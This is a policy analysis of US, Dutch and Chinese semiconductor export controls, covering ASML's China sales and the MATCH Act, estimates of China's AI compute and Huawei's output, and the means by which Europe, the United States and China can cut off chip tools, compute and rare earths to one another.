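|---|---|---|---|
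| Equipment sales in China | $13.5 billion | $28.3 billion | $49.6 billion |
| Naura and AMEC revenue | $0.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Revenue as a share of sales | 6.5% | 10.2% | 10.9% |

The two companies' share rose by almost four percentage points in the three years to 2022, but by less than one in the next two. Their sales kept growing quickly, but foreign suppliers' sales grew nearly as fast. The threat of stricter controls also helped foreign suppliers in the short term, because it led Chinese fabs to stockpile. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

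This does not prove that the controls had no effect. The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so fabs were already worried about their supplies before 2022. Fabs may also have needed time to switch to domestic equipment. Press reports in January 2026 put the domestic share of the equipment market at 35% in 2025, up from 25% the year before. These figures must use a broader count than the table, but a ten-point rise in one year would be much faster than before.

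Beijing was also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies, according to press reports in December 2025. The controls gave officials a good reason for such a rule, but fabs have to follow it even when an American supplier could legally sell them a better machine. Lifting the controls would therefore not necessarily bring orders back to American suppliers.

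Chinese commentators have made both arguments. The state-run *Global Times* published Dassen's warning and, a month later, Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, which quotes industry observers who think the move to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, the MATCH Act would speed up that move less than ASML fears.

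China's chip export figures are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Zhang reports that the value of these exports rose by 103.9% in the first eight months of 2026, but the average price rose by 95.8%, so the number of chips grew by only about 4%. The total also includes chips from foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's.

The controls probably sped up the use of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools, though nobody can say by how much. In lithography, the MATCH Act would add little to the state's already strong motivation, but it could lead fabs to use Chinese scanners more. If SMIC could not buy from ASML, it would have to run Aishengna's machines on real wafers and help to fix their faults, much as TSMC did for ASML. But a servicing ban would also hinder this work, because it is hard to test a new scanner in a fab whose other scanners are breaking down.

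Even if ASML is right, the controls could achieve their aim. Suppose a Chinese scanner good enough for 7 nm chips would be ready in 2036 under the present rules, but in 2033 under a full ban. Chinese fabs would lose about seven years of access to ASML's machines but get a Chinese one three years earlier. Washington might accept that if it cared most about the years before 2033. ASML would lose sales at once and face a competitor sooner, even if the bill did what its sponsors want.

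### What the controls cost the companies that export

Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied these costs in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). They used supply chain data to compare American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls with companies that had other Chinese customers. In the 20 days around an announcement, the affected suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse than expected. These suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total.

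The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with others elsewhere. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, not an annual loss of income, and it covers controls on many products besides chips.

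Some forecasts of the damage to American companies were too pessimistic. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group predicted that, if the restrictions then in place continued, American companies' share of world chip sales would fall from 48% to about 40% within three to five years. In 2025 it was 53.4%. The AI boom explains most of the difference, and the share might have been even higher without the controls. Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cut its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but by 2024 the largest toolmakers were selling far more to China than before the controls, mostly tools for making older types of chips.

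The larger cost may come later, if Chinese toolmakers keep the customers they have won and then compete abroad. Investors already worry about this. Sterling wrote that ASML lost about 10% of its market value, more than €60 billion, in two days in July after the first reports of Aishengna's scanner. That loss is nearly seven times ASML's current annual sales in China.

### How much research China pays for

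The expected drop in China's share of ASML's sales, from 33% in 2025 to 20% (about €9 billion) in 2026, may be misleading because the two figures may not count the same things. Tom's Hardware describes its figures of 41% for 2024 and 33% for 2025 as shares of the number of machines, but the 2024 figure matches China's share of machine revenue. China's share of revenue including service was 36% in 2024. If the 33% also leaves out service, ASML earned about €8.1 billion from machines in China in 2025, so its total Chinese revenue may hardly change in 2026.

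If ASML lost €9 billion a year of Chinese sales, it would not have to cut its research proportionally. Its 2025 research budget of €4.7 billion was about 14% of its revenue, and the same share of the Chinese sales would be about €1.3 billion a year. At the third quarter's gross margin of 57.5%, ASML would make a gross profit of about €25 billion in 2026, including about €5 billion from China. Without China, its gross profit would still be about four times its 2025 research budget, and it could sell some of the scanners to other customers while scanners are in short supply.

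Losing sales to China would hurt ASML more when demand elsewhere is weak. In 2023 and 2024, when many chipmakers outside China were delaying orders, Chinese fabs bought enough DUV machines to keep ASML's revenue growing.

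## How much AI compute do the controls take away from China?

In spring 2026 Chinese companies could use compute equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a seventh of the world's total. They rented more than a third of that compute in other countries. Without the controls they would probably have had the equivalent of 3 million to 5 million H100s, and the shortfall has grown since.

### From one EUV machine to a year's accelerators

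ASML rates its current EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts the speed in real fabs at about 75, with the machine running 90% of the time. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures. The table shows what one machine could produce in a year at each speed, assuming that a wafer holds 60 large dies, that 70% of them are usable once spare circuits have replaced faulty ones, and that each accelerator needs two dies, as Nvidia's Rubin does.

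| | At 75 wafers an hour | At 230 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures a year (90% uptime) | 590,000 | 1.8 million |
| 3 nm wafers | 30,000 | 91,000 |
| Usable dies | 1.2 million | 3.8 million |
| Accelerators | 620,000 | 1.9 million |

The slower speed is more realistic, partly because many of the machines in fabs are older models.

Both columns count only the processor dies. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin accelerators takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of memory. At 20 exposures per wafer, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. About three and a half machines can do that in a year. Patel estimates that those machines cost $1.2 billion and the gigawatt costs $50 billion.

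A gigawatt runs about 330,000 accelerators at 3 kilowatts each, so each machine supports about 95,000, less than a sixth of the 620,000 in the table. Memory accounts for part of the difference. The rest comes from Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers, which is about three and a half times what the processor dies alone would need. Some of those wafers must go to CPUs and networking chips, but Patel gave no breakdown.

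Even the lower figure, 95,000 Rubins, is large compared with Chinese output. By AMD's comparison of its racks with Nvidia's, a Rubin is about 8.5 times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers, so 95,000 Rubins equal about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s.

### What runs out first

A smuggled EUV machine would not give China much more compute, because Chinese companies would still lack Nvidia's designs and enough HBM. SMIC already makes more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

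Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors. The figures assume that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined lead in compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The ban on HBM currently limits Huawei more than any other control, but its effect is shrinking because Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. The controls on scanners will matter more towards the end of the decade, because Nvidia is moving to denser chips that SMIC cannot make without EUV.

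Packaging is less of an obstacle. Chinese contractors already have a large share of the ordinary packaging business, and Patel considers advanced packaging much easier to expand than chipmaking.

Electricity limits the United States more than China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building power plants could help China narrow the gap in AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year, and many Chinese data centres have empty space. China could therefore house and power many more accelerators than it can get.

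### Counting China's chips

Researchers usually compare chips in H100 equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. In spring 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up four sources of supply:

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales estimates, mostly from company accounts |
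| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from reported deals |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

For each simulation, ChinaTalk gave every uncertain input a range of possible values and drew from those ranges many thousands of times. The ranges are partly guesswork. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

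A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two estimates are independent, but their errors are wide enough that they could agree by chance.

Chinese official figures offer another check. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI compute, about 17% of the national total. That implies about 1,600 exaflops nationwide. If officials count 16-bit operations, as seems likely, this is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimates 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding compute rented abroad.

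H100 equivalents are a poor measure of how well a chip runs models. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s but match about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text. But the measure also undervalues Nvidia's newest systems, which are the hardest for China to get. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity index also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which have improved in the newest systems.

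China's share of the world's compute may be falling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%. ChinaTalk's figures put about 9% of the world's compute inside China a year later. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 dataset covered only some of the world's machines.

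Some individual American companies now have as much compute as all of China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make in the whole year.

### Computing rented abroad

Most American chip controls have depended on where a chip goes and who owns it, so a Malaysian data centre could buy Nvidia's best accelerators and rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. The largest such project in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia.

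Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double from about 2 gigawatts in 2026 to nearly 4 gigawatts in 2029. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 2 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100 equivalents if all the power went to accelerators, so ChinaTalk's estimate of a million is plausible. The leases do not include the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

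ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is doubtful, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre. The developer only has to send in the training data and fetch the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

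Renting gives Chinese companies access to chips that they could not legally import. The US government can cut off access to rented chips, which it cannot do with smuggled ones. If the Commerce Department's new rules and the defence bill's licences for remote access ended renting completely, China would lose more than a third of its compute by ChinaTalk's estimate, over twice as much as smugglers have supplied. Enforcement would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

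### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images let researchers check part of the national estimate against real buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Four densely cooled buildings could support 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a plume of water vapour were among the signs that three of them were running.

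They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had sold about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. The main uncertainty is which chips are in the racks and how many racks are full, since satellite images don't show either.

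The older chips China uses also need more electricity for the same amount of computing. Horinger's three running buildings use about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus, the American site that led the world in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Huawei's newer chips are more efficient. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 when running a model.

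Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 104,000 H100 equivalents when the fourth building opens, around the end of December 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it today. China is also trying to connect its smaller sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network across 40 cities that supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that is true, the network would only help China combine the chips it already has.

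### Forecasts of Chinese output

Epoch AI bases its forecast of Huawei's AI chip production on the number of wafers that Chinese memory makers will use for HBM. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

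Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents a year by 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would still be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The forecast depends heavily on how fast CXMT can expand and how many of its HBM stacks work. Huawei's share also depends on the measure used. In 2028 it would be 3.2% by memory bandwidth, instead of 1%.

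The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reaches similar conclusions in an article that argues for keeping the controls. It put Huawei's total computing power at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expected that share to fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring the company to half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated. A hundredfold increase from 2025 would give Huawei five times Nvidia's 2025 output, so the claim holds only if Nvidia's output grows more than tenfold in two years. According to Epoch AI, the compute in new AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is about sixfold over two years.

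Huawei may do better than these forecasts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei presented a faster chip schedule in September, but a faster schedule doesn't give it more memory. Both forecasts also compare only Huawei with Nvidia, so they leave out Google's TPUs on the US side and chips from Cambricon and Alibaba on the Chinese side.

### China without the controls

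To estimate what the controls have taken away, we need to know how much compute Chinese companies would have bought if nothing had stopped them. Three figures give a rough idea:

- Nvidia said in 2023 that China and other destinations affected by the controls had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue.
- China has about 22% of the data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count worldwide.
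- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 8% of worldwide AI investment, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion a year. The real Chinese share is higher, because ByteDance spends more than any of the three, and it would be higher still if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

A range of 15% to 25% seems reasonable. The table applies this range to 20 million H100 equivalents, ChinaTalk's figure for the world total. This assumes that the controls did not change that total, since factories were full and other buyers took the chips that China could not buy.

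| Chinese share without controls | Chinese compute without controls | Shortfall against 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0 million | 0.2 million (7%) |
| 20% | 4.0 million | 1.2 million (30%) |
| 25% | 5.0 million | 2.2 million (44%) |

The 2.8 million already includes licensed sales, smuggled chips, domestic chips and compute rented abroad. The uncertainty in that figure is larger than the shortfall in any of the three rows. If the true figure were 4.8 million, the controls would have taken almost no compute away from China, though they would still have left it with slower chips that cost more to run.

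The middle row, a loss of about 30%, is a reasonable best guess. The loss is modest partly because Nvidia could legally sell A800 and H800 chips to China until October 2023.

The shortfall for 2026 alone is probably much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100 equivalents this year, and 15% to 25% of that would be 3.5 million to 5.8 million. Huawei will make about 0.9 million, and Nvidia delivered less than 0.1 million under license in the quarter that ended in October. To fill the gap, smuggling, renting and other Chinese designers would have to supply another 2.5 million to 4.8 million this year, which is about as much as China had built up from all sources by the spring, or more.

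Demand on this scale is believable, because exporters asked BIS for permission to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips in six months. Some buyers may have asked for more than they needed in the hope of getting enough. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Washington is responsible for only part of the gap. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May, China would have had up to 800,000 more H100 equivalents by the end of October. Beijing discouraged imports, which explains at least some of that difference.

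### What Chinese developers say about compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it was trained with less compute.

The following month Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that his team used most of its compute to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research for the next generation. According to press reports, he gave Chinese companies no more than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found Chinese technology leaders generally cautious about their prospects.

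Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported in August 2025 that a Huawei executive thought Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on compute. A year later, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The shortage weakens the executive's claim, and also the argument that American chip sales take business from Huawei.

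### Running and training models on Ascend chips

In July 2026 somebody leaked a transcript of a long meeting between Liang and investors. In it he reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham tested this ratio and found that it depends on the work:

| | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
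|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Running models | 3 to 5 |
| Training the largest models | 8 to 10 |

Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Ascends could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's users at the time. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on the Ascend 950. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that these chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a smaller model. None of this shows that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for the first and most expensive stage of training.

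Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

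Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, so Cunningham infers that they were Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs or comparable chips. If so, the run would have taken 50,000 of them about 33 days. Meituan's account is consistent, but outsiders have not confirmed it. LongCat is also well behind the best models.

Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, probably needed slightly more than twice as much compute. Cunningham estimates that a training run of that size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, because developers first train many smaller models to find out what works. A company with slower chips can wait longer for its final run to finish, but it will also have tried fewer ideas beforehand.

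Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Epoch AI expects them to for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

### Can better algorithms make up for scarce chips?

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than one would expect from the gap in hardware. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The index covers only one skill, though, and American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

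A large gap in compute can produce only a short delay. Suppose a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Its effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3). If it has an eighth of its rival's compute, it will match the rival's present results in about a year, since ln 8 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.03. Chinese developers seem to do better than that, partly because they can learn from American research and products. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on large numbers of Claude's answers.

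Chinese developers' discoveries about efficiency give them only a temporary advantage, because they publish more of their methods than American companies do. American companies can read the papers, apply the same methods and run them on more and faster chips. Some people argue that the controls have backfired by forcing Chinese developers to be efficient. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, where many of these developers publish their models, links the scarcity of chips to the spread of efficient open models. LongCat and K3 are efficient because they use only a small fraction of their parameters for any token. But developers with plenty of chips also want to save compute.

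Efficiency helps China reach any fixed level of ability, and no chip control is likely to prevent that for long. It helps less with the number of people and businesses that Chinese AI can serve. A company that halves the compute needed for each answer can serve twice as many users, but a rival with six times as many chips can copy the method and do the same. As companies start to run thousands of AI agents at once, the chip shortage may limit how widely China can use its models more than how good its best models are.

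## What can Europe, the United States and China withhold from one another?

Each of the three can cut off something that the others' chip industries need, but some cuts take effect much faster than others. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and simple car chips in 2025, some car factories stopped within weeks. If Europe stopped selling lithography machines to American fabs, the fabs could run for a year or more on the machines they have, and Washington could halt ASML's production in the meantime. All three also depend on Taiwan, which none of them could replace this decade.

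### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states can use economic links as weapons. Most traffic in many networks passes through a few hubs because newcomers gain most from joining the ones others already use, as when a bank chooses a payment system. A state that controls a hub can collect information from it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

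To do either, the state needs effective jurisdiction over the hub. It also needs laws, agencies and political norms that allow it to use that jurisdiction.

Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two cases, the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks send payment instructions. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but American officials obtained its data after the attacks of September 2001. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure, and suspended Iranian banks again in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions that the EU opposed. On the internet, American agencies could collect data from American companies, but the government had much weaker powers to cut other countries off.

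### Who controls ASML?

Like SWIFT, ASML is based in Europe, but Washington also has leverage over it. According to *The Fab*, an online book about the industry, about 80% of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to Europe and 13% to the United States. But the American share includes the EUV light source, which nobody else makes. ASML also has almost no home market, since Europe provided less than 1% of its revenue in 2025 (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

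The United States also has stronger institutions. The EU has no equivalent of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and leaves licensing to its member states. Schenk (2026) argues in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* that the Dutch government therefore faces any retaliation alone, and that other governments exploit this.

The Dutch controls mostly fit the theory, since the main ones followed American pressure. In *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, van der Lugt (2024) writes that Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. In *The Limits of Leverage*, the commentator guywj argues that having ASML has led others to pressure the Dutch more.

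ASML has given the Netherlands some influence. The United States spent years negotiating for Dutch controls and exempted Dutch exports from its December 2024 export rules. The Dutch government could delay and soften American demands but could not make Washington drop them.

ASML could also supply information. When Lutnick suggested that an EUV machine had reached China, the company replied that it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, according to Casteels. A government could probably use the same telemetry to learn how heavily each fab was using its machines.

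### What each power could cut off

| Cut | Main products | How soon it would hurt | Substitutes | Cost to the side that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Europe | Parts for ASML, AI chips, design software, AI models | Models at once, ASML's output within weeks or months | None for the EUV light source | Fewer EUV machines for Intel and TSMC |
| Europe to United States | Scanners, parts and servicing | Servicing within months, new machines after a year or more | Nikon for some immersion scanners, none for EUV | ASML loses its American parts |
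| United States to China | AI chips, design software, chipmaking machines | Months to years | Huawei's chips, smuggling, local tools | Lost sales, and stronger Chinese rivals |
| China to United States | Rare earths, gallium, germanium | Weeks, once stocks run out | Resale through other countries; new refineries take years | Buyers pay for new suppliers |
| Europe to China | DUV scanners, parts and servicing | Servicing within 12 to 18 months, sales after about three years | Stockpiled machines | About a fifth of ASML's sales |
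| China to Europe | Rare earths, packaging of simple chips | Weeks | Few in the short term | Lost customers, and investment elsewhere |

How quickly an export cutoff does harm depends mainly on whether the buyer uses the product up. A car factory needs new magnets and chips every day and may hold only a few weeks' stock, while an ASML scanner can work for decades with maintenance. ASML's monopoly is stronger than China's hold on most metals, but withholding new scanners takes longer to do harm.

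Governments can cut off software and online services fastest. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, and lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, Casteels reports. In May 2025 the US government told the three main suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. Chinese designers could keep using the software they had, so the interruption probably did them little harm, but a longer one would have cut them off from updates for new manufacturing processes.

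Some European think tanks have considered whether Europe could threaten China with a ban on DUV scanners. Tom's Hardware estimated that such a ban could cost ASML a quarter of its revenue. The Chinese government knows that the Netherlands would have little reason to accept that loss to settle a dispute over, say, car tariffs.

Washington can also put pressure on Europe outside the chip industry. The United States supplied nearly 60% of the EU's liquefied natural gas imports in 2025, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026).

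### Could Europe refuse machines to American fabs?

ASML can normally ship scanners to the United States under a general EU authorisation. To block these shipments, the Dutch government would have to require individual licences and then refuse them.

A European ban on shipping new ASML scanners to the United States would have little effect on American AI companies such as Nvidia and AMD, because TSMC makes most of their chips in Taiwan. The ban would hurt Intel, Micron and the American plants of TSMC and Samsung. To affect Nvidia, Europe would also have to stop shipments to Taiwan, which would punish TSMC, ASML's largest customer, for something the US government had done.

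The United States could respond within days by withholding parts, which would stop ASML from making EUV machines. American companies would suffer too, but ASML would lose most of its income while American fabs were still running on the machines they already had.

Europe could therefore not credibly threaten a full ban over an ordinary trade dispute. The threat would be more credible if Washington had already cut off ASML's parts, because Europe would then have less to lose. A smaller measure, such as slower licences for High-NA machines, might also work. It would trouble Intel, which designed its 14A process for those machines, and would delay only a few of ASML's sales. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s invisible hand in the chip race* reports that both ASML and imec are wary of becoming geopolitical tools.

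### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's broadest legal basis for retaliation is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as another country applying, or threatening to apply, a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act.

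The MATCH Act fits this definition closely because it threatens ASML's trade unless the Netherlands changes its export rules. But the EU must also consider whether the other country has a "legitimate concern that is internationally recognised" and whether that country first made a serious attempt to settle the matter. Washington would cite China's military and the negotiations the bill requires.

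The procedure has four main steps:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. The member states decide whether it is coercion, normally within ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to assess whether the EU should respond.
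4. The Commission proposes countermeasures, which again need a qualified majority. They normally take effect within three months.

The procedure would last about 15 months if every step took its full normal time, while the original MATCH Act gives allies five months. The EU could move faster, and if the coercion is only a threat, it can adopt countermeasures in advance that take effect the day the other country acts.

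The permitted countermeasures include tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on exports, even of goods already under export control. The EU could therefore withhold ASML's machines by a joint decision, so the Dutch government would not have to act alone.

The response must not exceed the injury to the EU. In *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, the law firm Houthoff expects the Commission typically to match countermeasures to the value of the trade or investment affected. If ASML lost $9 billion of sales, the upper estimate for the MATCH Act, countermeasures of equal value could cover more than 30 EUV machines, probably more than American fabs receive in a year.

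The EU had never used the instrument by January 2026, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute. That month Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to use the instrument, but Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, hesitated (DW), and most member states were sceptical, according to the Associated Press (2026). Trump then withdrew the threat. Chatham House saw this as a sign that the instrument works as a deterrent, but the evidence is weak, because a sharp fall in share prices that week may also explain the withdrawal. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, had warned that failing to invoke the instrument would suggest that the EU could never respond to coercion together.

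### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has tested its own chokepoints several times. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in power electronics, radar, optical fibre and infrared lenses. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced a large package of chip controls, China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States.

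The ban raised prices but did not stop the trade. According to press reports in July 2025, American antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply. This suggests that Chinese metal was reaching the United States through other countries, much as Nvidia's chips reach China. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%.

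China has greater leverage with rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which make magnets stronger or more resistant to heat. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, in response to American tariffs.

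Chinese magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for a week, and several European parts makers shut production lines. According to press reports in June, Chinese officials asked applicants for export licences for detailed information about their products and customers. If officials could use this information to learn which foreign factories were most vulnerable, the licences had a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect.

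The April list includes yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines from plasma. Its price outside China rose more than tenfold in 2025. Scanners also need strong magnets to move their stages, but the maker of a machine that sells for hundreds of millions can absorb a very high price for a few kilograms of metal. A complete cut-off would be much more serious.

In October 2025 China added five elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made products containing its rare earths. Magnets and certain other goods would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese material made up 0.1% or more of their value, so €1 of dysprosium would have been enough in a €1,000 magnet assembly. The usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25%. China also said it would review, case by case, exports for making logic chips at 14 nm or below.

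China suspended the October rules in November 2025, before the part covering foreign-made goods took effect, so nobody knows whether Chinese officials could have traced such small amounts of metal through factories abroad. The United States built its own foreign direct product rules over decades and still struggles to enforce them.

The suspension has not settled the dispute. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends the same day. China also extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, but the ban still applies to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).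 The licensing requirements of April 2025 remain in force.

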